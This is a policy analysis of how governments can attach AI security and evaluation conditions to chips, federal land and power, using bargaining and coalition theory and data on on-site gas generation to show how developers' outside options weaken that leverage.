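# Outside options that let AI developers bypass state-controlled chips, power and land

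## Which inputs governments control and what conditions they have attached

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, need specialized chips, electricity to run them and sites for the data centers that house them. Governments have some control over all three. Two US measures from January 2025 and at least one detailed think-tank proposal were designed to use that control as leverage. Developers would get better or faster access in return for protecting their models from theft, letting officials test them for dangerous abilities, or both.

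A conditional input is chips, power or land that a government supplies or licenses only to developers that accept stated obligations. The offer is an inducement, unlike a legal duty, which binds everyone whether or not they want anything from the state. Developers that accept common safety or security obligations form a coalition, and one that declines to join is a holdout. Whether a holdout loses anything by declining depends on its outside option, the best result it can get without accepting the conditions. If a company can buy private land, install gas turbines there and open on the same date as it would on government land, the offer of government land gives the state little leverage.

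### Owning, licensing and permitting

Developers' main difficulty is getting enough power quickly. A single AI campus can need a gigawatt or more, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote in rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones* that transformers take one to two years to arrive, that the largest maker of gas turbines had reportedly sold out beyond 2030, and that developers withdraw more than 70 percent of the energy projects waiting for a grid connection. A government that can shorten any of these waits has bargaining power with developers.

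A government can control an input in one of three ways. The simplest is to own it. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the federal government is offering about 245 acres for data centers and power plants, and as landlord it can choose its tenant and write the lease. Owning the land gives it only limited control, though. Under the U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), which covers the Oak Ridge land, the lease includes no utilities unless the parties negotiate them separately.

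Governments can use licensing to control inputs that private firms make and sell. The US government does not manufacture AI chips, but its export rules forbid shipping advanced ones to many destinations without a license, and officials can attach conditions to a license. Export licensing does not cover domestic purchases, so a US developer buying chips for a site in the United States does not need an export license.

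The third way governments control an input is by permitting its use. A power plant or a large building needs environmental approvals, which officials can grant quickly or slowly. Statutes on air, water and endangered species give those officials little basis for asking how a company guards its AI models, so a government can realistically offer only faster approval in exchange for conditions. The Defense Production Act, a US law, lets the government move chosen orders to the front of a supplier's queue, so it can similarly offer faster delivery of turbines and transformers that it neither owns nor licenses.

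### Executive Order 14141

On January 14, 2025, six days before he left office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). It told the Departments of Defense and Energy each to find, if possible, at least three sites on their own land for a "frontier AI data center". The order defined this as a data center able to produce a model that roughly matches or beats the state of the art. Companies would compete for the sites, build at their own expense and own what they built. The departments were to solicit proposals by March 31, 2025 and choose winners by June 30. Construction was to be under way by January 1, 2026, with the data centers in full operation by the end of 2027.

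Section 4(h) set out the terms that the two departments were to write into the leases. These are the ones that matter most here:

- Clause (iv) required tenants to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security. The standards covered everything at the site, including model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. (Whoever copies the weights has the model.) The AI Safety Institute, then a unit of the government's standards agency NIST, was to help choose the standards and write new guidelines for frontier training.
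- Clause (v) required data center owners or operators to sign a memorandum with the same institute, so that the two sides could carry out joint research and evaluations on models developed, run or stored at the site, looking for national-security and other significant risks.
- Clause (vi) required reports on whose money stood behind the infrastructure and the models, and let the departments limit the involvement of particular investors on national-security grounds.
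- Clause (vii) added recurring assessments of the models' national-security implications, plus government access to the models on terms no worse than market rates.
- Clause (ii) required enough new clean power to cover the data center's planned needs, matched to its consumption hour by hour.

Tenants also had to pay all costs, including fair market rent; plan to offer spare computing capacity to small firms; and either buy a share of US-made chips or help qualify them.

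These terms were a real but weak safety measure. The evaluation clause set no pass mark and attached no consequence to a bad result. The departments had to include the terms only to the extent that they judged them lawful and in the public interest. The obligations were also tied to the site, so a company could lease federal land for one campus, train its most sensitive model in a private building elsewhere, and have no obligations to the institute for that model, as long as the model was not used at the federal site or in the work done there.

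In exchange, the tenant got land at the market price, but the main benefit was saved time. According to the American Public Power Association's summary, agencies would assign staff to permits for these sites, the Defense Department would start environmental analysis early, and the Energy Department would help with transmission lines and grid connections.

No developer appears to have leased land under the order. Leases required a competitive solicitation, and the Energy Department named 16 possible sites in April 2025. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) describes the September 8 request for proposals at Idaho National Laboratory as the first of its kind under President Trump. The order had ended almost seven weeks earlier, so the Energy Department almost certainly granted no lease under it. The Defense Department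 had the same deadlines, and no award by it is known.

### What replaced it in July 2025

President Trump revoked the Biden order on July 23, 2025, in section 4 of Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The new order expanded the benefits. It directed the Commerce Department to launch financial support for qualifying projects, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives or purchase agreements. It also told agencies to create new exemptions from environmental review and set a presumption that federal funding for less than half of a project's cost would no longer trigger such a review by itself. The Interior and Energy Departments were to offer sites, and the Defense Department could lease land on military bases.

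Under the new order, a project qualifies if it commits $500 million in capital spending, adds more than 100 megawatts of electrical load, has a role in protecting national security, or is chosen by one of four cabinet secretaries. No clause concerns model weights, evaluations or the AI Safety Institute. The order also drops the clean-power requirement and includes gas turbines and coal equipment among the components it is meant to speed up. Its references to security concern matters such as protecting the military bases that host projects.

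### Special Compute Zones

Four months before the revocation, the Institute for Progress (2025) had proposed stricter terms in a submission for the administration's AI Action Plan. It wanted the government to designate Special Compute Zones, where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. The government would speed up environmental review in these zones, use the Defense Production Act to prioritize turbine and transformer orders, and lend money for new kinds of power plant. In return, companies would commit to security strong enough to keep out a hostile state. The Institute suggested starting from existing standards, such as FedRAMP High (the strictest tier of the federal government's security rules for cloud services) and the Pentagon's top certification level for contractors. It acknowledged that these standards were not designed for AI and would not stop the best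 attackers, so government specialists would have to help directly with staff screening, secure design and penetration testing.

The argument behind the proposal is that AI developers underinvest in security because they are racing each other. Security against the top Chinese state-backed hacking groups costs money and slows work down, and much of the benefit goes to the public rather than to the firm that pays. A firm that invests properly on its own therefore risks falling behind those that don't. If security were tied to something that speeds construction, firms would no longer lose ground by investing in it.

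Suppose, with invented numbers, that strong security adds four months to a project. If a zone that requires it takes a year off the wait for permits and turbines, a member opens eight months ahead of a rival that stayed out. But if the rival finds another way to save that year, the member opens four months behind. The incentive to join therefore lasts only while the zone is faster than anything available outside it. Priority on equipment orders preserves that lead better than the other benefits do, because moving a member to the front of a sold-out order book also delays the other buyers, including firms that stayed out.

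Fist saw three gaps in the Biden order. It opened federal land without a full plan for the permitting problems this would bring or any tool for the turbine shortage, it required clean energy when gas would have to supply much of the near-term power, and its security requirements were too weak. The second criticism is slightly overstated, since the order's definition of clean energy allowed fossil plants that capture at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide, but that exception would have helped few developers in a hurry. Fist asked the Trump administration for a new order to close the gaps. Executive Order 14318 did much to speed up permitting and dropped the clean-power rule, but it left out the security commitments. That makes the zones less attractive to developers now, because a large project can already get much of the faster permitting without making any commitments about its models.

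### The AI Diffusion Rule

The other January 2025 measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, attached conditions to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, published it on January 15. The rule extended the license requirement for advanced chips to the whole world but included ways to avoid it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, summarized the rule's stated purpose as getting chips and models to those willing to accept "certain safety and security mitigations".

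The main route for large companies was validated end-user status, which let companies that the bureau had vetted in advance receive controlled chips without a new license for each shipment. The rule created two versions of this status. The universal version was for companies based in a group of favored countries and could be used across most of the world. The national version was tied to a single country and came with a cap on chips.

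The Bureau of Industry and Security set nineteen numbered conditions for that status. Data centers had to meet the FedRAMP High requirements, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify compliance every year. The conditions also banned windows in the server core and covered guards, vetting of anyone with unescorted access, and detection of insider threats. Twice a year, the company had to account for its chips at each facility. A universal end user could put no more than 25 percent of its computing power outside the favored countries and no more than 7 percent in any one of those other countries, and a US company had to keep at least half in the United States. The bureau measured these shares by adding up the total processing performance (TPP) of all the chips, TPP being its standard measure of a chip's computing power.

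One condition dealt with theft of model weights over a network. Companies had to store the weights of their most advanced models on dedicated machines, review every interface through which data could leave, and cap each interface's output at the rate its legitimate job required. If the cap was still high enough for someone to extract the full weights within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. A hypothetical one-terabyte weights file could be extracted in six months at about 63 kilobytes per second. That is very little for a commercial service, so this restriction would have applied to most ordinary customer-facing systems.

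Several conditions also bound parent companies and subsidiaries, so they covered more of a business than the site-by-site terms of Executive Order 14141. A company that broke them could lose its status worldwide, and with it access to future chips. But the conditions addressed theft, diversion and foreign influence. None of the nineteen required testing a model's capabilities, and a closing exemption let companies deliberately publish their model weights. A developer that built only in the United States did not need the status.

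The bureau never enforced any of this. On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the compliance dates, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that the official in charge told staff not to enforce it in the meantime. The conditions still appeared in a copy of the regulations from August 2026, shown in CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*. The bureau formally rescinded the rule through an interim rule released in November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

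### What is conditional now

Chip exports still come with conditions, mostly about who the customer is. A January 2026 Federal Register rule allows case-by-case licenses for selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China if the exporter certifies, among other things, that US supply is sufficient and that the recipient has adequate security procedures. It also requires independent testing of the chip's performance specifications, but not of any AI model. A November 2026 rule adds licensing for foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

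A safety clause would be easiest to attach to federal land, but none has come to light. The Oak Ridge request cites Executive Order 14318 as part of its basis, and its objectives include "secure and scalable infrastructure" and support for the Department of Energy's own research. Bidders are subject to a ban on "entities of concern" and must disclose foreign connections and undergo a due-diligence review. The department chooses among them based on their project plans, experience, finances and the return to the government. Neither the objectives nor the selection headings mention model evaluations or the protection of model weights. Holland & Knight (2025) noted that at Idaho the department promised favorable consideration to bidders who would build new nuclear power alongside the data center.

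That is not proof, because tenants negotiate the final terms. For instance, the government picked the contractor Amentum for the Savannah River Site in South Carolina in July 2026, but MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* reported that the choice only opened lease talks. The tenant also may not be an AI developer. Brookfield, which plans to lease the department's land at Paducah, Kentucky, is an investment firm, according to POWER's *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site*. A clause about models in such a lease would bind Brookfield directly, but would bind the developer using the machines only if Brookfield wrote it into its own contracts.

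## How an alternative supply changes a developer's decision to join

A developer offered federal land or a chip license with conditions attached will weigh what the offer saves against what the conditions cost. An alternative supply reduces the saving, and we can calculate by how much with a small model.

### The inducement premium

Let c be the compliance cost: everything the developer spends or gives up because of the obligations, including the value of any months that security work adds to the project. The inducement premium, P, is how much better the conditional input is than the developer's best outside route, before that cost:

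P = v·ΔT + ΔK

Here ΔT is the extra delay on the outside route, in months, v is the value to the developer of having its capacity one month earlier, and ΔK is the extra money the outside route costs (negative if that route is cheaper). The developer joins the coalition if c is no more than P.

The numbers in this example, and all later ones about developers, are illustrative. Suppose v = $200 million a month, ΔT = 6 months, ΔK = $600 million and c = $1 billion. Six months at $200 million plus the $600 million gives a premium of $1.8 billion, which exceeds c by $800 million, so the developer joins. If a quicker supply of turbines cuts the extra delay to two months, the premium falls to $1 billion and the developer is indifferent. If the outside route is as fast as the government's, the premium is only $600 million, which is less than c, so the developer stays out.

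The alternative does not have to match the government's offer on cost or timing. In this example, the developer is still better off with a private campus that opens a month late and costs $600 million more, because it avoids a billion dollars of obligations.

Compliance takes time as well as money, so v can affect both sides of the comparison. Suppose $800 million of the $1 billion compliance cost comes from a four-month delay for security work, and the other $200 million is direct spending. With ΔT at three months, a developer that values a month at $200 million still joins, because its premium is $1.2 billion. A developer that values a month at $500 million has a premium of $2.1 billion but a compliance cost of $2.2 billion, so it refuses. When the offer saves fewer months than compliance takes, the developers that value time most are the first to refuse. They are probably the ones closest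 to the frontier, whose membership matters most.

### The slowest input sets the date

A data center needs chips, power and land. If the developer pursues all three at once, the site can open only when it secures the last of them, so an alternative source for either of the other two may not open the site any sooner.

Suppose the developer buys its own chips, which take 18 months to arrive wherever it builds. On private land, the site and its permits take 20 months and the grid connection takes 24. The government offers a site where land and power will both be ready within 18 months, so ΔT is six months. If the developer finds private land that is ready immediately, it still waits 24 months for the grid, so the premium doesn't change. If it instead keeps the original land and installs gas turbines that run after 12 months, the land becomes the bottleneck and the site opens at month 20. ΔT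 falls to two months, and at the earlier cost figures the developer is indifferent between joining and building alone. It has to replace both the land and the grid connection to match the government's date, and then it no longer has a reason to join.

The government would save a developer no time by offering land quickly if the developer still had to wait 24 months for grid power. This is a weakness of the Oak Ridge offer, which does not include power by default.

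Some steps have to happen in order. If a developer cannot apply for a grid connection until it controls the land, it waits for the land and then for the connection, so saving a month on either wait lets the site open a month sooner.

### Developers that use both routes

The formula treats the government's site and the private site as rivals. A developer that is short of computing capacity may want both.

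If one private site can open as early as the government's, a company that wants a single campus has a ΔT of zero and declines the government's offer. A company that wants two campuses will build the first on the private site. If it would have to wait nine months for another private site, ΔT for the second campus is nine months, the premium is $2.4 billion with the other figures unchanged, and the company takes the government's site as well. The decision therefore depends on the delay for the developer's next campus, after it has used up its best alternatives. Those alternatives can run out because turbine makers and landowners have a limited amount to sell. But this argument fails if the developer runs short of chips or money before it runs short of sites, because it then can't use an extra site.

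When a company uses both government and private sites, the safety the government gets depends on which sites the obligations cover. Site-by-site terms like those of Executive Order 14141 leave out the private campus. Company-wide obligations include it but cost the company more. If compliance costs $1 billion per campus, a company with two campuses would pay $2 billion for a premium of $2.4 billion. It would still join, but not if a slightly better private site reduced the premium below $2 billion.

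### Bargaining over the terms

In the analysis so far, the government sets its terms and the developer accepts or rejects them. But tenants on federal land negotiate their leases, and a developer with a mediocre private site might hope to use that site to bargain for easier terms.

An alternative supply may not change a developer's decision to join. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tests the outside option principle, which holds that an alternative affects a bargain only if the bargainer would actually leave and take it. A threat to leave for something worse than the current offer is not credible, so the other side can ignore it. In the experiment, the principle predicted outcomes better than the then usual method, which treated each side's alternative as what it gets if talks fail and split the remaining gain equally.

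*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) sets out a theory of how outside options affect a bargain. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of 1, and each round of delay multiplies its value by δ, a number below 1. A player who has just refused an offer may leave for an outside option. If neither player's option is attractive, the first proposer gets 1/(1 + δ), which is close to half when rounds are short. The responder's option changes the split only when it is worth more than δ/(1 + δ), also close to half. The responder then gets exactly what the option is worth, and the proposer keeps the rest.

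Suppose a government site is worth $4 billion more to a developer than having no new campus. The developer and the government bargain over how much of that value the developer must spend on security and testing, and each dollar spent is worth a dollar to the government.

| Value of the private alternative | Most the developer would accept (P) | Obligations under the outside option principle | Obligations if the two sides split the difference |
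|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| $1.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.0 billion | $1.25 billion |
| $2.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.75 billion |
| $4.0 billion | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under the principle, the first $2 billion of the alternative's value costs the government nothing. Each dollar beyond that reduces the obligations by a dollar. The government could obtain at most the premium, and it may settle for less in a negotiation.

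This result applies to particular bargaining rules. The survey by Binmore and colleagues reports that if a player can leave right after the other side rejects its offer, there are several possible outcomes, including some in which a final-offer threat works. *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options* also finds several possible outcomes when only one side can leave, as would be the case if a developer had a private site and the government had no other applicant.

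A government with two applicants for a site also has an outside option. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea study a seller who can trade with either of two buyers, one of whom values the good more. The principle predicts that patient players will settle on a price of half the higher value, or the lower buyer's full value if that is greater. So a second applicant helps the government only if that applicant values the site more than half as much as the first does. But they also find equilibria at every price from half the higher value up to all of it, some with costly delay, so I would not rely on the principle to forecast lease terms precisely.

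### Why coalitions tend to stay small

The decision also depends on what other developers do. If several of them slow down to meet their obligations, a holdout can release its next model before theirs and take some of their customers. It would give up that advantage by joining. If the advantage is worth g, the developer joins only when c + g is no more than P. With g at $500 million, the offer in the first example has to save four and a half months instead of two. The advantage probably grows as more rivals join, so the last developer would be the hardest to recruit.

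Economists have studied this problem in price cartels. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models a fixed number of identical firms, some of which hold back output to raise the price. The outsiders sell as much as they like at that price and always earn more than the members. The paper quotes the economist George Stigler, who wrote that the promoter of a merger can expect "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

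A cartel can hold together even when outsiders earn higher profits than members, because a member that leaves also pushes the price down. Let in(k) be a member's profit when the cartel has k members, and out(k) an outsider's. The cartel is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, allowing for the effect of its own departure, so out(k − 1) ≤ in(k). It is externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining, so in(k + 1) ≤ out(k).

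d'Aspremont and colleagues prove that a stable cartel always exists when the number of firms is finite. Start with one member and add another whenever an outsider would gain by joining. When no outsider would, the coalition is stable, since the last firm to join gained by doing so and has no reason to leave. In their worked example the only stable size is three, whenever the industry has at least four firms. Three firms out of five would be a majority of the industry, but three out of fifty would hardly affect the price.

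AI developers may lack the incentive that holds such a cartel together. When a firm leaves the cartel, the price falls and the firm shares the loss. But if a lease fixes each AI developer's security obligations, the others carry on as before when one leaves, and the one that left still gets the full benefit of their restraint. The premium then has to be most of a developer's reason to stay.

Treaties have a similar weakness. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that agreements no third party can enforce achieve little when many countries share the resource. The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, sets out a version of his model with ten identical countries that can each cut pollution. Signatories choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, and each outsider chooses the cuts that are best for itself. The countries' combined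 net benefit is 38,000 units with no agreement and 200,000 with full cooperation. The largest stable agreement has three members and raises the total to 57,200, about 12 percent of the possible gain.

The same figures show how large an outside inducement it would take to enlarge the group. The last column is the difference between the two columns before it.

| Members, counting the one deciding | Its benefit if it joins | Its benefit if it stays out | Inducement needed |
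|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,600 | 4,600 | 0 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 6,200 | 600 |
| 6 | 8,800 | 11,800 | 3,000 |
| 8 | 13,600 | 20,600 | 7,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 32,600 | 12,600 |

The inducement rises so steeply because members make deeper cuts as the group grows. If a government fixed the obligations in advance, it would need the same inducement for every country under these payoffs. With competing developers, it would still have to offset the growing commercial advantage of staying out.

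Repeated dealings help sustain cooperation less than one might expect. If every country threatened to stop cooperating forever after a single breach, any number of them could sustain full cooperation, provided they cared enough about the future. But the threat isn't credible, because after a breach they would all prefer to resume cooperating. When the FAO text allows only threats that countries would still be willing to carry out after a breach, the largest sustainable group shrinks as the stakes rise. In one set of calculations, it falls from 102 countries to 67 as the gains from cooperation slightly more than double.

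### Climate clubs

One way to reduce free-riding is to make staying out of an agreement more expensive. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) simulates an agreement whose members keep a minimum carbon price at home and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The model covers 15 regions over a single period, based on 2011 data. Each region weighs its cost of cutting emissions against the damage it avoids and the effect of the tariffs.

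He tested carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton, each with tariffs from 0 to 10 percent in one-point steps, for a total of 44 combinations. For each combination, an algorithm picked groups of regions at random and switched them in or out of the club if every region in the group would gain. It stopped when it could find no such switch or when the membership began to cycle. This is a stricter test than internal and external stability because it lets several regions leave or join together.

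When the carbon price is $25 and the other high-income countries are already in the club, a 4 percent tariff makes joining better for the United States than staying out. Without a tariff, the US gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining. With the tariff, it loses $8.6 billion by staying out and gains $35.5 billion by joining. Most of the change comes from the $36.7 billion that the US gains as a member by taxing imports from countries still outside.

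No region joined at a zero tariff. At target carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, a 2 percent tariff was enough to bring in every region, and at $50 a 5 percent tariff secured more than 90 percent of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not bring in every region. With medium tariffs, the global average carbon price was lower under the $100 target than under the $50 target, because most regions preferred paying the tariff to joining. Six of the 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff never produced a stable membership. At $50 and 2 percent, for example, the club cycled among small groups with about three members on average.

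Nordhaus explains the failure at $100 by noting that a higher target makes joining more expensive but leaves the penalty for staying out unchanged. Conditional inputs have the same limitation, since stricter security rules raise the cost of joining (c) but not the premium for staying out (P). Suppose five developers have premiums of $0.6, $1.0, $1.4, $1.8 and $2.2 billion. Four would join if the obligations cost $1 billion each, but only one would join at $2 billion, so total spending on security would fall from $4 billion to $2 billion.

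A tariff is also a stronger instrument than a withheld site, because it puts a cost on trade that a non-member already has, and that cost rises as the club grows. Nordhaus finds that non-members still gain overall if the tariff is modest, because they benefit from the members' emission cuts. Withholding a site does not worsen a developer's outside option, which may be good. Giving members priority on turbine orders is closer to a tariff, because it also delays outsiders.

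Nordhaus's simulations assume that trade law would allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation, and he presents them as an extended example rather than a treaty proposal. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may be neither credible nor legitimate.

### Where firms differ from states

A government can pass a law that covers every company in its territory, whereas a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. A developer with a private site and turbines would still have to obey that law, so the premium matters only as long as the government relies on inducements.

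Firms can also make promises that courts will enforce, as the FAO text points out. A lease with heavy penalties could keep a developer from leaving after joining, but it would not give the developer a reason to sign. The same text notes that many countries outlaw cartel agreements between firms, and those laws might also prohibit a pact among rival developers to slow down.

There are far fewer leading AI developers than countries, which should make a coalition of developers easier to hold together than a climate club. But one holdout may do much more harm. Climate damage builds up with each ton emitted, so a club that covers most emissions prevents most of the avoidable damage, whereas a single AI company outside the coalition could lose control of a dangerous model's weights. Nordhaus left catastrophic thresholds out of his climate club model and suggested that they could make coalitions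 unstable when several countries join or leave together.

The models also treat the players and their locations as fixed. But a company can move its data centers abroad, rent computing power or merge with a rival, and investors can found new companies that have not joined.

Finally, members of a climate club profit from the tariffs they charge, so outsiders have reason to believe the threat. A government that turns away a developer that refuses to join, by contrast, gives up rent and investment, and perhaps computing capacity that it wants at home. A developer that expects more offers like Executive Order 14318, with no conditions on its models, has little reason to accept obligations now.

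## On-site gas power as a substitute for a grid connection

A developer that cannot wait for a grid connection can burn natural gas to generate power at its own site. Power produced at or beside a data center and used there is called "behind-the-meter" because it does not pass through the meter that counts electricity where the site's wires join the public grid. Developers generate power this way mainly to shorten their time to power, the months from deciding to build until a site has the electricity it needs.

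Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026) puts the wait for a US grid connection at 36 to 84 months, compared with 12 to 24 months to build the data center itself. In Virginia's "Data Center Alley" the wait can reach seven years, according to *Bypassing the Grid* by Michael Thomas, whose firm Cleanview tracks power and data center projects through permits and satellite images. A five-year average from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory is also often cited, but it measures how long new power plants take to connect and start operating, so it is only indirect evidence about data centers.

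### Getting gas to the site

Energy Transfer, a pipeline company, has contracted to deliver 150 million cubic feet of gas a day to the Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas. That is enough for about 750 megawatts of engines, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). A 1-gigawatt plant of the same kind would therefore need about 200 million cubic feet a day.

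Even if a pipeline runs past the site, the developer needs a firm contract, which reserves a maximum daily quantity of gas at a stated delivery point. Under an interruptible contract, the pipeline company can cut deliveries when the line is full. A pipeline can also fail, so a site without a grid connection may need a second gas line, stored liquefied gas or generators that can burn another fuel.

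The time a new pipeline takes depends heavily on where it runs. In Texas, a line that stays inside the state is regulated mainly by one agency, the Railroad Commission, and some data center developers now build their own. One has budgeted $120 million for a 31-mile extension. But the developer of a purely private line cannot force landowners to sell, so a single refusal can make it change the route. In Louisiana, a 13-mile line is due to take 19 months from the federal filing to first service. It will fuel new utility plants that will supply a Meta campus through the grid.

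Project Jupiter in New Mexico shows how pipeline problems can delay on-site gas power. Oracle is developing the campus for OpenAI as part of Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, and its design includes 2.45 gigawatts of on-site power. Thomas reported in mid-2026 that the state had blocked the pipeline meant to fuel it. According to Holbrook and colleagues, the project was late in September but still going ahead. The pipeline was due to enter service on August 15, 2026, but still had no approved route on that date. Its builder now promises February 1, 2027, which would require the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to approve it faster than any comparable line on record. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and full power in mid-2028.

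Some suppliers can truck in compressed gas while a pipeline is under construction, which helps a site start but adds another possible source of delay.

### Choosing a machine

The most efficient gas plants are large combined-cycle plants. A gas turbine drives one generator, and its hot exhaust boils water for a steam turbine that drives a second. Utilities usually buy these plants. The equipment takes years to arrive, and construction takes about two more.

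Data center developers mostly choose smaller machines. Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted to drive a generator. Industrial turbines work on the same principle but are designed for use on the ground, with lower temperatures and simpler parts. Piston engines are similar to car engines but larger. Fuel cells produce electricity from gas without burning it, by stripping out hydrogen and combining it with oxygen. They emit far less smog-forming pollution than the other machines, which makes air permits easier to get.

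| Machine | Size of one unit | Delivery time | Capital cost per kilowatt | Share of the fuel's energy turned into electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large combined-cycle plant | Hundreds of megawatts | 36–84 months | $2,300–2,500 | Over 60% |
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | 18–36 months | $1,700–2,000 | About 33–40% |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | 12–36 months | $1,500–1,800 | About 33–40% |
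| Piston engine | 0.5–20 MW | 15–24 months | $1,700–2,000 | 38–43% |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | 3 months at best | $3,000–4,000 | 49–57% |

Most of the figures for the smaller machines come from *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025). The cost and delivery time of the large plants come from Rabobank, as does the three-month figure for fuel cells, which originated with Oracle. The efficiencies of engines and fuel cells are calculated from the fuel they use per kilowatt-hour. A kilowatt-hour is 3,412 British thermal units (BTU), so an engine that burns 8,500 BTU per kilowatt-hour is 40 percent efficient. The efficiencies of small turbines are calculated by working backward from Pandey and colleagues' estimate that adding a steam stage makes a turbine plant 50 to 80 percent more efficient.

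With gas at $4 per million BTU, that engine burns $34 of fuel per megawatt-hour, and a combined-cycle plant burns about $23. For a site drawing a steady gigawatt, the difference is roughly $100 million a year.

Renting a turbine is faster than buying one, if one is available. Thomas notes that GE says it can install its 35-megawatt trailer-mounted model in 14 days. The fuel cell figure also needs caution for large projects, because production is limited. Bloom Energy, which has nearly all the orders, was making about 1 gigawatt of fuel cells a year in mid-2026 and planned to reach 2 gigawatts a year by the end of 2026. Project Jupiter alone would need more than a year's output at the higher rate.

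Most purchases depend mainly on which generating equipment is available. For a 200-megawatt plant serving Meta in New Albany, Ohio, the energy company Williams combined three models of industrial turbine with 15 piston engines. A mixed fleet is harder to maintain, and Pandey and colleagues infer that Williams cared more about the opening date than about ease of maintenance. Crusoe, which builds data centers for OpenAI, ordered 1.2 gigawatts of turbines from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power plant.

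### Spare units and batteries

The US grid has delivered power 99.93 percent of the time over the past ten years, which means about six hours of outage a year. When one generator on the grid fails, thousands of others can make up the loss, but an isolated site has to buy its own spare generators.

Pandey and colleagues consider a data center that draws 200 megawatts. It would need 26 engines of 11 megawatts each, for a total of 286 megawatts. Normally 23 of them run at about 80 percent of full power. If one stops, the other 22 increase their output slightly. The remaining three are kept ready to allow for maintenance. With 30-megawatt turbines, the site would need nine, with seven running.

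Large turbines are harder to back up. A site that relies on a 400-megawatt turbine needs a second one of that size, or a fleet of small machines, in reserve in case it stops, and the extra capital cost offsets some of the fuel saving. Small machines create more maintenance work. A fleet of 500 engines, each due for minor servicing every 2,000 hours, needs about 40 services a week.

Developers can reduce the cost by tolerating more outages. Many of Meta's own AI data centers aim for only 99 percent availability and have no backup generators, according to *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026). That target allows about 88 hours of outage a year. Training can usually resume from the last saved copy of the model after an outage, but customers lose access when a site that serves them goes down.

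AI training also makes power demand spike and dip within milliseconds, SemiAnalysis explains, because the chips in a training cluster all calculate at once and then all exchange data at once. At xAI's first Memphis data center, swings of 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second were wearing out turbine shafts, so xAI installed 150 megawatts of batteries to smooth the swings. Liberty Energy, a supplier of on-site power, said in July 2026 that battery capacity averages half of gas capacity across its data center clients. These batteries typically hold two to four hours of power, so they cannot replace a generator that is out for days.

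Fuel cells are harder to run without the grid than engines are. A circuit breaker detects a short circuit by the surge of current it causes. Engines and turbines supply five to ten times their rated current during a short circuit, but fuel cells and batteries supply only 1.2 to two times theirs, which may be too little to trip an ordinary breaker. Fuel cells also respond slowly, so Bloom pairs them with supercapacitors, which release stored charge very quickly. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that Project Jupiter would need about 1.6 gigawatts of supercapacitors, compared with 58 megawatts in the existing precedent.

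### What it costs to skip the wait

Rabobank estimates that on-site gas power for data centers costs $100 to $165 a megawatt-hour, compared with $90 to $95 from the grid. The on-site cost depends on the number of spare machines, the price of gas and the years of use. Rabobank's *The marathon* (2026) models in more detail how the machines age. In that model, power from engines costs an average of $107 a megawatt-hour after five years of operation, while the average US industrial customer pays $86 for grid power.

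A site that draws a steady gigawatt uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year, which gives the following extra costs:

| Comparison | On-site power, per MWh | Grid power, per MWh | Extra cost per year for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 estimate, smallest gap | $100 | $95 | $44 million |
| June 2026 model, engines at year five | $107 | $86 | $184 million |
| May 2026 estimate, largest gap | $165 | $90 | $657 million |

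These extra costs are large for an electricity buyer but small relative to an AI company's revenue. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a cloud company earns $10 to $12 billion a year from each gigawatt of AI computing. At $10 billion, the highest extra cost in the table equals 24 days of revenue. Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* puts the extra cost at 2 to 6 percent of disclosed revenue. Revenue overstates the benefit of opening early, because the company also has to pay for chips and staff. But even at the $200 million a month used in the earlier examples, a year's delay costs $2.4 billion, more than three times the highest extra cost of power.

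Holbrook and colleagues go much further and claim that a gigawatt can bring in $100 billion a year for a company that sells access to its own models. That figure comes from their commercial model, and the case for on-site power doesn't depend on it.

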